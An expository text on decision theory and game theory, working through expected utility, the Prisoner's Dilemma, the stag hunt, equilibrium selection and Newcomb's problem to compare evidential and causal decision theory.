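# Evaluating choices made under uncertainty about other agents' actions

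## What does an agent need in order to choose when others are choosing too?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. The agent may be a person, a company, a country or a computer program. Some of its uncertainty is about things that make no choices, such as tomorrow's weather, but many outcomes also depend on what other agents do. A seller wonders whether the buyer will pay, and a driver at a narrow bridge wonders whether the oncoming driver will wait. Game theory, which took shape in the 1940s and 1950s, is the study of choices that depend on one another.

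The two subjects fit together well enough for most everyday problems, but difficulties arise when an agent's own choice is evidence about what another agent will choose. Suppose two people reason very much alike, and each must decide whether to cooperate with the other. If one of them finds that she leans towards cooperating, she has learned something about what the other is likely to do. Is that a reason for her to cooperate? According to the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, philosophers have argued about problems of this form for over fifty years without reaching a consensus. Following the argument requires a few terms, which are easiest to introduce through a decision that involves only one agent.

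### Expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the parts of every decision problem with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her acts are taking the umbrella and leaving it. The states are the things outside her control that affect the result, here rain or no rain. Each act combined with each state gives an outcome, such as being dry but encumbered.

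The problem involves two kinds of numbers, credences and utilities. An agent's credence in a state is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability. The utility of an outcome measures how strongly she prefers it.

| | Rain (credence 0.6) | No rain (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 |

The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by a probability. For an act A and states S₁ to Sₙ, with Cr for credence and U for utility:

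EU(A) = Cr(S₁) × U(A in S₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ) × U(A in Sₙ)

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Expected utility theory is the view that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, so the walker should take her umbrella.

A ranking of the outcomes is not enough to determine the choice. If the utilities were 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry and free, the order would be the same as before, but leaving the umbrella would now have the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. This is because getting wet would be only 2 worse than carrying the umbrella, while walking dry and free would be 4 better. The unit and the zero point are arbitrary, since multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes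 which act has the highest expected utility.

Most decision theorists now read utility as a record of whatever the agent prefers, selfish or not, so someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners has a higher utility for giving. In a game, an agent's payoffs therefore already reflect her concern for others, if the utilities are right. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* explains that the theory is a way of assessing choices, and that an agent can choose well by its standards without doing calculations or even having the concept of expected utility.

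### Evidence without influence

Credences change with what an agent learns, and conditional probability puts a number on the change. The probability of X given Y, written P(X | Y), is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of Y:

P(X | Y) = P(X and Y) / P(Y)

If the probability of X given Y is higher than the probability of X, the two events are positively correlated, and learning that one has occurred is evidence for the other.

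Two events can be correlated without either causing the other. Hans Reichenbach gave the example of a small theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) supplies numbers for it. The food is bad on 10% of nights. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill on a bad night and a 10% chance on any other night, which makes 17% overall. If the two illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on about 2.9% of nights (17% × 17%). The actual figure is 7.3%. A stage manager who hears that the leading lady is ill should therefore raise her estimate of the chance that the leading man is ill too from 17% to about 43% (7.3% / 17%).

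The food made him ill, not the leading lady. A stage manager who already knew about the food would learn nothing about him from her illness, since his chance of being ill is 0.8 whether or not she is. In Reichenbach's phrase, the common cause "screens off" one effect from the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a simpler example. Somebody tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. That is evidence that the coin favours heads, and hence that the next toss will land heads, but the first toss has no effect on the second. A conditional probability measures how good a sign one event is of another, but not whether bringing about the first would make the second more likely.

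### The running game

The uncertainty can also come from a second agent instead of the weather. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Bill owns a blue cap and Rose a red one, and each likes the other's colour better. Each can give the cap away or keep it, and neither knows what the other will do. Suppose each values their own cap at 1, the other's cap at 2, both caps together at 3 and no cap at 0. Game theorists call giving the cap away cooperating and keeping it defecting. The payoff table lists the row player's utility first.

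| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if each player does best by defecting alone, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst by cooperating alone. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor separately invites to confess.

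If Bill cooperates, Rose gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Bill defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. One act dominates another if it does better whatever the others do, so defecting dominates cooperating for Rose, and by the same reasoning for Bill. Yet if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Rose only has to know her own payoffs to reason this way. She does not have to know Bill's payoffs or believe that he is rational.

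The formula for expected utility gives the same result. Let q be Rose's credence that Bill will cooperate:

EU(cooperate) = 2q + 0(1 − q) = 2q

EU(defect) = 3q + 1(1 − q) = 2q + 1

Defecting is ahead by exactly 1 however much Rose trusts Bill. But q is the same in both lines, so Rose has assumed that her credence about Bill doesn't change with the act she considers.

The mathematician John Nash gave the standard description of where such a game will settle. His *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) defined an equilibrium point as a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is the best reply to the rest. No player can gain by changing its own strategy alone from such a set, now called a Nash equilibrium. In a game that two people play once, with one move each, the simplest strategies are just the acts. In the table, if both players cooperate, either gains by switching, going from 2 to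 3. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gains by switching, going from 0 to 1. If both defect, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium.

An equilibrium is stable, but not necessarily good. Nash's own paper includes a game of the same shape, with payoffs of 1 each for one pair of moves, −1 each for the opposite pair, and 10 against −10 for the mixed ones, though he did not dwell on it. Flood and Dresher thought that their game counted against treating Nash equilibria as the natural solutions of games. Nash explicitly assumed that the players neither communicate nor work together. The test for an equilibrium changes one player's strategy while the others stay fixed. This is reasonable for Bill and Rose, who have never conferred, but less obviously so when one player is a copy of the other.

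### How another's choice can relate to the agent's own

How an agent should treat its uncertainty about another agent's choice depends on what determines that choice. The other's choice may be independent of the agent's own. Suppose a guest is picking between two parties and hopes to avoid Bob, who will pick at random. Her credence that Bob will be at the first party is 0.5 whichever one she goes to, and she can treat him much as the walker treats the rain. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* has a version in which Bob wants her company and has a 50% chance of finding out where she is going. Her credence that he will turn up at her party is then 0.75 (the 0.5 chance that he finds out, plus half of the remaining 0.5). Here her choice causally influences his, and everyone agrees that she should take this into account.

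The other agent's choice may also share a cause with the agent's own. Twins, for example, share genes and usually an upbringing. In the trust game, one player, the truster, decides how much money to hand to another in the hope of getting some back. The review *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms* reports Cesarini and colleagues' finding that identical twins' behaviour as trusters correlated at 0.13 in an American sample and 0.25 in a Swedish one, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The figures for fraternal twins were 0.07 and 0.01. In *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins*, 53 pairs of identical twins aged 7 to 13 agreed with each other on a set of questions more than fraternal twins (85 pairs) or unrelated siblings of the same age (42 pairs) did. So an identical twin who decides to trust a stranger has some weak evidence that her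 sister would do the same. All these pairs are much less alike than the twins in philosophers' examples, who are sure to think alike.

Finally, the other party's choice may depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *What is a credit score?* describes a credit score as "a prediction of your credit behavior". Lenders use it to decide whether to make a loan and at what interest rate. By the time the borrower chooses whether to pay an instalment, the lender has already made both decisions, and paying cannot change them. Still, if the scores are reasonably accurate, borrowers who pay on time will tend to have better rates. Newcomb's problem, the best-known thought experiment in this area, is an idealized version of this situation in which the predictor is almost never wrong.

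Prediction has the causal structure of a shared cause, because the same habits shape the borrower's past record and her next payment. But the lender is responding to the borrower, or at least to a forecast of her, whereas Cesarini's twins were not responding to each other. The strength of the link depends on how accurate the forecaster is, and two agents who are nothing alike can be linked in this way.

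### Acts and policies

The choice can also be described narrowly, as an act, or broadly, as a policy. An act is one option chosen at one moment, while a policy is a rule that fixes an act for every situation or observation the agent might meet. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published 1954), which set out the classic form of expected utility theory, gives the example of a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl is an act. Breaking it into a saucer, then adding it to the bowl if it is good and throwing it out if it is rotten, is a policy.

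Savage treated the choice of a whole policy as a single decision, under the motto "Look before you leap". He conceded that, taken to its limit, this would require people to settle every detail of the rest of their lives in advance. He called that "utterly ridiculous" and said that nobody could plan even a picnic this way. He proposed applying the method to small, self-contained problems, though he could give no exact rule for choosing them. The difference between an act and a policy matters more when someone is predicting what the agent will do. A credit score, for example, is a forecast of how a person handles debts in general, which is closer to a policy than to any one payment. Some theorists conclude that agents should evaluate policies rather than individual acts.

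### States that do not depend on the act

Savage's formula uses the same credence in each state for every act, which is sound only if the choice of act makes no difference to how likely the states are. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the problem with a student who takes "will pass" and "won't pass" as her states. She has more fun in either state if she does not study, so not studying dominates. By the same reasoning, a guest who drove to a party should drink, since drinking is more pleasant whether or not there is a crash on the way home. Suppose the student's utilities are 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without study and −2 for failing without it. If she is 90% confident of passing when she studies and 20% when she does not, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying −0.6, so she should study. She can also avoid the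 mistake by choosing states that studying does not affect, such as "I would pass only if I studied."

When the states in a decision table are another agent's choices, it is harder to say how to fix a table whose states depend on the acts. Bob's random pick causes no difficulty. But a twin's or predictor's choice is causally independent of the agent's act, because nothing the agent does now can affect it, and yet probabilistically dependent on the act, because the act is evidence about it. In the umbrella case the two kinds of independence go together, so the walker doesn't need to know which one the formula requires. Evidential decision theory requires states that are probabilistically independent of the acts, while causal decision theory requires states that are causally independent of them. In the running game, the two theories therefore disagree about whether an agent facing its own twin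 may use a higher q in the line for cooperating than in the line for defecting.

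## How should an agent choose when others' choices are independent of its own?

When nothing links Bill's choice to Rose's, she can use the same credence about him for each of her acts, and evidential and causal decision theory recommend the same act. She still has to decide what that credence should be, because it is an input to the expected utility formula. The credence made no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in many other games the best act depends on it.

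### The stag hunt

Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in his 1755 discourse on inequality, imagined early hunters who could catch a stag only if each kept to his post. If a hare came within reach, he thought, a hunter would chase it and care little that his companions lost the stag. In the two-player version, Bill and Rose each decide, without conferring, what to hunt. Either can catch a hare alone, and it is worth 3. Hunting stag is worth 4 to each if both do it, and nothing to a player who does it alone.

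| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If q is Rose's credence that Bill will hunt stag, then:

EU(stag) = 4q + 0(1 − q) = 4q

EU(hare) = 3

She should hunt stag only if q is above 3/4. Neither act dominates the other, and there are two Nash equilibria in which the players do not randomize, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. A hunter who is sure the other will hunt stag does best by hunting stag too, so the obstacle to cooperation is doubt about the other hunter rather than a temptation to exploit her.

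John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 book on equilibrium selection compares such equilibria in two ways. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets more in it, so the stag equilibrium payoff-dominates the hare equilibrium. Risk dominance depends on how much each player would lose by misjudging which equilibrium the others are playing. A hunter who deviates alone from the stag equilibrium loses 1 (4 − 3), while one who deviates alone from the hare equilibrium loses 3 (3 − 0). The equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses is risk-dominant, so hare, with a product of 9, risk-dominates stag, with a product of 1. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium's act is also the best choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either act. Here, that player's expected payoff is 2 from stag and 3 from hare.

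Harsanyi and Selten derived risk dominance from an account of how expectations form, which van Damme and Carlsson (1993) set out step by step in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*. An outside observer knows that each hunter has some credence q that the other will hunt stag, but not what it is, so the observer treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Since a hunter hunts stag only if q is above 3/4, the observer puts the chance of that at 1/4. If the hunters themselves start from this forecast, so that q = 1/4, stag has an expected payoff of 1 and hare 3. Both therefore hunt hare, and neither has a reason to change.

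The result depends on the observer spreading credence evenly, which the theory simply assumes. Where the two criteria conflict, Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first, so their full theory recommends stag. The usual defence is that the hunters know they would persuade each other to hunt stag if they could talk, and can therefore reach the same conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson objected that this comes close to assuming that the players reason as a group. They asked whether the reader would accept a bet that wins $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. Mutual acceptance is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but accepting is worthwhile only if one's credence that the stranger will accept is above 0.9, and they thought that many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first. Harsanyi's later paper, *A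 new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), instead uses the strength of each player's incentives to use each strategy to estimate how probable each equilibrium is, and selects the most probable.

### What follows from the other player's rationality

Rose may know that Bill, unlike the weather, is rational and believes that she is too. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently asked how much a player can conclude from such knowledge. A strategy is rationalizable if a player can defend it with a chain of beliefs that never attributes an irrational choice to anyone. Rose's strategy must be a best reply to her credences about what Bill will do, any strategy she thinks he might use must be a best reply to some credences he could have about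 what she will do, and so on indefinitely.

With two players, this amounts to repeatedly deleting dominated strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives an example in which Ann picks a row and Bob picks a column, with Ann's payoff listed first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
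| **Bottom** | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

Bob does better with left than with right whatever Ann does, so a rational Bob never picks right. Bottom was attractive to Ann only because of the 4 in the right-hand column. Once she rules that column out, top dominates bottom, which leaves four combinations and no further deletions. Ann and Bob still want to end up at top-left or middle-centre, but they can't work out which from the fact that both are rational.

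In the stag hunt, Rose can defend hunting hare by saying that Bill will hunt hare because he expects her to, because he thinks she expects him to, and so on. She can defend hunting stag the same way. Bernheim concluded that rationality alone does not require anybody to play a Nash equilibrium. In one of his games, each player has four options, and the only equilibrium gives each a payoff of 3. The first and third options are also rationalizable, through a cycle of attempts to outguess the opponent. If both players stick to these options and outguess each other equally often, they average 3.5.

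A complication arises with more than two players, because the others' choices may be correlated with one another even if they are independent of the agent's own. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, Charles is playing with Ann, who goes up or down, and Bob, who goes left or right. One of his options pays 3 if Ann goes up, another pays 3 if she goes down, and a third pays 2 for up-left or down-right. If he thinks that up-left and down-right are the only possibilities and equally likely, the third option is worth 2 to him and the others 1.5 each. If he thinks Ann and Bob choose independently, the third option is never best, whatever credences he has about each of them. So Charles needs credences about what the others will do together. (Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium builds on links of this kind.)

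### When beliefs amount to an equilibrium

Rationalizability requires each player's beliefs to make sense on their own, but a Nash equilibrium also requires the players' beliefs to be consistent with each other. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, gave conditions that guarantee this. They call the probabilities a player assigns to the others' acts her conjecture, and they say she knows something if she assigns it probability 1. They proved that, in a two-player game, if both players know the payoffs, know that the other is rational and know the other's conjecture, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

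In the stag hunt, for example, suppose Rose's credence that Bill will hunt stag is 0.6. She will hunt hare, and Bill can deduce this because he knows her credence, her payoffs and that she is rational. His credence that she will hunt stag must therefore be 0, so he will hunt hare too. But Rose knows his credence, so she can deduce what he will do, and her own credence should have been 0 all along. Only three pairs of credences avoid such a contradiction: both 0, both 1, and both exactly 3/4. At 3/4 each hunter is indifferent, so neither can deduce what the other will do. This third pair corresponds to the equilibrium in which both players randomize.

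Aumann and Brandenburger showed that equilibrium between two players doesn't require common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on forever. Many theorists had supposed that it did. With three or more players, their theorem does require common knowledge of the players' conjectures about each other's actions. It also requires a common prior, meaning that differences between the players' probabilities come only from differences in their information. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by accident.

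Knowing another person's conjecture is a demanding requirement. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has about customers' bargaining, though they did not want to overstate its importance. Two strangers who meet once in a forest have no comparable information about each other. Even if they did, the theorem would leave Rose with three possible credences and no way to choose among them.

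### Is a credence all she needs?

A Bayesian, who expresses all her uncertainty as probabilities, may wonder why she needs equilibria. *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Kadane and Larkey, 1982) argues that in a game played once, the only opinion that matters to a player's choice is her opinion about what her opponent will do. Her other beliefs about him matter only through their effect on that opinion. Suppose Rose thinks Bill is equally likely to be a bold hunter, who would hunt stag with probability 0.9, or a timid one, who would do so with probability 0.2. Her credence that he will hunt stag is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, so she should hunt hare. The calculation is the same whether Bill is her friend or her enemy, and whether or not the two of them are in equilibrium.

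Kadane and Larkey also observed that no principle of Bayesian rationality determines what a player should believe about other players' choices. As Isaac Levi summarized their position in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, it is an empirical question for a player whether the others are rational, or think that she is, and she should use whatever evidence she has about how they behave.

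Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that this discards important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He thought game theory could help people form reasonable expectations even when the players are not fully rational. Knowing that the players are rational is more useful in some games than in others. Ann can infer that Bob will not pick the right-hand column, which is enough to stop her picking the bottom row, but Rose cannot infer whether Bill will hunt stag, since a rational Bill might do either. Kadane and Larkey could in any case treat Bill's rationality as further evidence about him, but they reject using a solution concept as a substitute for missing evidence.

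### Levels of reasoning and focal points

Level-k theory, which economists including Dale Stahl, Paul Wilson and Rosemarie Nagel developed in the 1990s, replaces the endless chain of beliefs with a short one. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, in most versions at random. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. Suppose everyone in a large group names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Random choices average 50, so a level-1 player names 33 and a level-2 player names 22, while the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to name 0.

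In the stag hunt, a level-0 player who picks at random hunts stag half the time. A level-1 player therefore hunts hare, and so do players at every higher level. But if level-0 players hunted stag four times in five, players at every higher level would hunt stag. However many steps of reasoning a strategic player takes in this game, their choice depends entirely on what they assume about people who are not thinking strategically.

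Thomas Schelling drew attention to a different kind of evidence, which is that some options stand out and people can expect each other to notice this. He called such options focal points. For example, two people may have to meet in New York without being able to communicate, when the payoffs don't favour any meeting place. In Bernheim's telling, natives of the city go to Grand Central Station, tourists go to the Empire State Building, and the members of each group generally find each other. When a native has to meet a tourist and each knows the other's habit, no single place stands out. Bernheim thought that Nash equilibria could be focal in the same way, for instance if the players had agreed on one beforehand. But he wrote that whether a player can count on the other to see it that way is a question "of psychology, not rationality."

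In a stag hunt, people who have hunted stag together for years may find it the obvious choice because of its higher payoff, while other groups may find hare just as obvious because it is safer. In laboratory experiments, people often fail to coordinate on the better equilibrium.

### Global games

So far, the players have known the payoffs exactly. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, showed that a small amount of doubt about the payoffs can leave only one equilibrium. In a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a range, and each player privately observes them with a slight error.

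In the stag hunt, let x be the value of a hare, which depends on how many hares are in the forest. At first, the hunters consider all values of x in a wide range equally likely, and this range extends below 0 and above 4. Each hunter then looks around and estimates x. Their errors are small, independent and drawn from the same distribution.

1. A hunter whose estimate is above 4 hunts hare, since a hare is worth more to her than even a successful stag hunt.
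2. Suppose Rose's estimate is 4, or a hair below. Bill's estimate is as likely to be higher than hers as lower, so there is about a half chance that he is above 4 and will hunt hare. Stag is therefore worth about 2 to her at most, while hare is worth about 4, and she hunts hare as well.
3. Both hunters can work this out, so the point above which they hunt hare moves down, say to 3.9. A hunter with an estimate of 3.9 is now in the position Rose was in, and compares at most 2 for stag with 3.9 for hare. The point goes on moving down until it reaches 2.
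4. The same argument works from the other end. A hunter whose estimate is below 0 hunts stag, and one who is right at that boundary has at least a half chance of company, so stag is worth at least 2 to her. This boundary moves up until it also reaches 2.

So each hunts hare if their estimate of a hare's value is above 2, and stag if it is below. When a hare is really worth 3, both hunt hare, even if their errors are so small that each is certain they would both do better with stag. They lack common knowledge of this. Rose knows that a hare is worth about 3, but she can't rule out that Bill thinks that she thinks, and so on through many steps, that it is worth more than 4.

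Risk dominance also puts the dividing line at 2, and van Damme and Carlsson proved that the two approaches generally agree in two-player, two-act games as the errors shrink to zero. Harsanyi and Selten had to assume the hunters' initial expectations, whereas here the credence of 1/2 at the boundary follows from how the hunters get their information. The method now has many uses in economics. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare trace much of this work to a 1998 paper by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin on currency attacks, in which speculators profit only if enough of them attack at once.

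The selection is less robust with more players. Suppose three hunters must all take part to catch the stag, which is worth 4 to each, and a hare is worth 1.4. In the global game, a hunter at the boundary is equally likely to have the lowest, middle or highest estimate, so the chance that both companions hunt stag is 1/3. Hunting stag is then worth 4 × 1/3 = 1.33, so hare is selected. On Harsanyi and Selten's definition, each companion independently hunts stag with probability 0.65, which makes hunting stag worth 4 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 1.69, so stag is selected. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended the uniqueness result to many players and actions in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, for games in which higher actions by some players make higher actions more attractive to the rest. But they found that the selected outcome can depend on fine details of the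 errors.

The result also depends on what the hunters are uncertain about. In a variant that van Damme and Carlsson took from Rousseau's own story, each hunter runs a small, separate risk of meeting an irresistible hare, and the forest is otherwise as everyone believes. With two hunters and ordinary hares worth 3, hunting stag when not tempted is still an equilibrium if that risk is at most 1/4. Hunting hare is also an equilibrium, so the problem of selecting between them returns. Van Damme and Carlsson concluded that the appropriate model depends on the context. For Rose, the choice of model depends on whether she and Bill are both estimating one shared quantity or each facing private temptations.

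### Choosing without a single probability

Rose may have no precise credence about what Bill will do. Gilboa (2014) argues in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* that rationality does not require her to have one. Maxmin expected utility, which he and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, lets her use a set of probabilities instead. She calculates each act's expected utility under every probability in the set and chooses the act whose lowest expected utility is highest.

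Suppose Rose can only place q between 0.6 and 0.95. Stag is then worth between 2.4 and 3.8, and hare is worth 3 whatever q is. Under the maxmin rule, she compares the lowest values, 2.4 and 3, and hunts hare. If she had used the midpoint of her range, 0.775, stag would have been worth 3.1 and she would have hunted it. The maxmin rule has her hunt stag only if her whole range lies above 3/4. If she knows nothing about Bill, her range runs from 0 to 1 and the rule values stag at 0. The rule explains why a cautious person might prefer hare without being pessimistic about Bill in particular. Its drawback is that it uses only the lowest probability in the range. With a range from 0.74 to 1, Rose would still hunt hare, even though stag is the better choice at nearly every probability in that range.

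### What all these methods hold fixed

These methods give Rose different beliefs about Bill, or different ways of using them, but in each case she holds his choice fixed while she compares what stag and hare would bring her. This is true of maxmin too, even though the worst probability can differ from act to act. The guest who wants to avoid Bob assumes that he is probably at the first party when she evaluates that one, and probably at the second when she evaluates the second. But the set of probabilities stays the same, and she doesn't think that her choice tells her anything about his.

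The theorem that a dominated act is never a best reply relies on the assumption that others' choices are independent of the agent's own, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If Ann believes that Bob will match whatever she does, cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma may be rational for her. The same belief could change Rose's choice in the stag hunt. Before deciding, she might put the chance that Bill will hunt stag at 1/2, which gives hare an expected payoff of 3 and stag 2. If she is also sure that he will do the same as she does, she may instead compare 4 for stag with 3 for hare.

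## How do evidential and causal decision theory treat a choice that is correlated with another's?

When Rose compares 4 for stag with 3 for hare, she uses a different credence about what Bill will do for each act. Evidential decision theory (EDT) allows this, while causal decision theory (CDT) allows it only if her act would influence his. Philosophers have mostly debated this difference using Newcomb's problem, in which the other party is a predictor.

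### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick published it in 1969.

A being offers a person two boxes. Box 1 contains $1,000. Box 2 contains either $1 million or nothing. She may take both boxes or only Box 2. The being has already predicted her choice, and it put the million in Box 2 only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. If it predicted that she would leave the decision to chance, for example by tossing a coin, it left Box 2 empty. She knows all this. As far as she knows, the being has never been wrong about her, and it has often been right about other people in the same situation.

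*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) points out that in Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are opaque and the chooser has "enormous confidence" in the prediction. Later versions usually make Box 1 transparent and state how accurate the predictor is.

| | Million in Box 2 | Box 2 empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Take only Box 2** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

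Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each column, so it dominates. But someone who takes both will almost certainly find Box 2 empty, while someone who takes only Box 2 will almost certainly find the million. Nozick thought both arguments were powerful. He later read 148 letters from readers for Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) and counted 89 for taking only Box 2 and 37 for taking both.

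### The two formulas

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is the classic statement of EDT. Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave CDT its first widely known form in 1978, developing a suggestion that Robert Stalnaker had made in a letter to David Lewis. The two theories weight the same utilities by different credences:

EDT: EU(A) = Cr(S₁ | A) × U(A in S₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ | A) × U(A in Sₙ)

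CDT: EU(A) = Cr(A □→ S₁) × U(A in S₁) + … + Cr(A □→ Sₙ) × U(A in Sₙ)

The act A, the states S₁ to Sₙ and the utilities U are as in the umbrella example. Cr(S₁ | A) is the agent's credence in S₁ conditional on her doing A. A □→ S₁ means "if I were to do A, S₁ would be the case", and Cr(A □→ S₁) is her credence in that sentence. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1981, reprinted from 1978) starts from the idea that a person weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act.

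Conditional credences and credences in conditionals correspond to two ways of supposing something. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates them with the supposition that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If we add this to what we already believe, we conclude that something must have stopped Hitler from using them, because we know he didn't. If we instead ask what would have happened had Germany acquired them, we conclude that he would probably have used them. EDT treats a supposed act as a piece of news, as in the first case, and CDT treats it as a change to the world, as in the second.

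The two credences agree when the act influences the state, as studying influences the chance of passing an exam, but differ when the act is only a sign of the state. James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) put both theories into one framework. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proved a general theorem about when an agent's preferences fit an expected utility formula, and the result is EDT or CDT depending on how one interprets the formula's probabilities.

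### Both theories on Newcomb's problem

Suppose Rose faces the two boxes and her utility is proportional to money. Let p be her credence that the being predicted correctly, whichever act she considers. For EDT:

EU(Box 2 only) = 1,000,000p + 0(1 − p) = 1,000,000p

EU(both) = 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

Taking only Box 2 has the higher expected value when 2,000,000p is more than 1,001,000, so the being's accuracy, p, must be above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance. At 90%, the accuracy Schmidtz and Wright use, the expected value is $900,000 for taking only Box 2 and $101,000 for taking both boxes.

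For CDT, let m be Rose's credence that the million is in Box 2. Nothing she does now can put it there or remove it, so her credence that it would be there if she took one box is m, and so is her credence that it would be there if she took both:

EU(Box 2 only) = 1,000,000m

EU(both) = 1,000,000m + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by 1,000 whatever m is, and p does not appear in either line. The being's accuracy can affect m, since Rose may become more confident of finding the million if she expects to take only Box 2, but a change in m affects both lines equally. Under CDT, Rose should therefore take both boxes even if she is certain that the prediction is correct.

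The figure of 0.5005 depends on two simplifications. The first is that each extra dollar adds the same utility, however much money a person has. If utility grew with the square root of money, the threshold would be about 0.508. The second is that p is the same for both acts, which doesn't follow from a good track record. Schmidtz and Wright credit this point to Isaac Levi. Suppose the being predicts that 10 people out of 1,000 will take only Box 2 and is right about 9 of them, and that it is right about 891 of the other 990. Each kind of prediction is 90% accurate. But 108 people took only Box 2 (9 predicted correctly and 99 incorrectly), and only 9 of them, or about 8%, found the million. EDT uses the 8% figure and still recommends taking only Box 2, because only 1 of the 892 people who took both boxes found the million. The expected amounts are roughly $83,000 for taking only Box 2 and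 $2,100 for taking both. EDT recommends taking only Box 2 if the probability of the million given that act exceeds its probability given taking both by more than 0.001.

The disagreement can also look like one about how to draw the table. Nozick drew a second one, with columns for whether the prediction is right or wrong:

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Take only Box 2** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
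| **Take both boxes** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Here neither act dominates. If Rose puts a credence of 0.9 on the left-hand column for both acts, Savage's simple formula gives her EDT's answer. These columns are acceptable under EDT because her confidence in the prediction is the same whichever act she considers. They are not acceptable under CDT because which column is actual depends causally on her act. If the being predicted that she would take both boxes, she would make the prediction right by taking both and wrong by taking only Box 2.

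### The running game

The same method works for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Rose's match probability p is now her credence that Bill will do the same as she does. For EDT:

EU(cooperate) = 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p

EU(defect) = 1p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p

Cooperating has the higher expected value when 4p is more than 3, so EDT recommends cooperating if p is above 3/4. At p = 0.8, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. At p = 0.5, her choice is no evidence about his, and defecting is better by 1 under EDT, as in the earlier calculation.

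Under CDT, Rose's credence that Bill would cooperate is q whether she cooperates or defects, so the earlier calculation still holds and CDT recommends defecting at any match probability, including 1.

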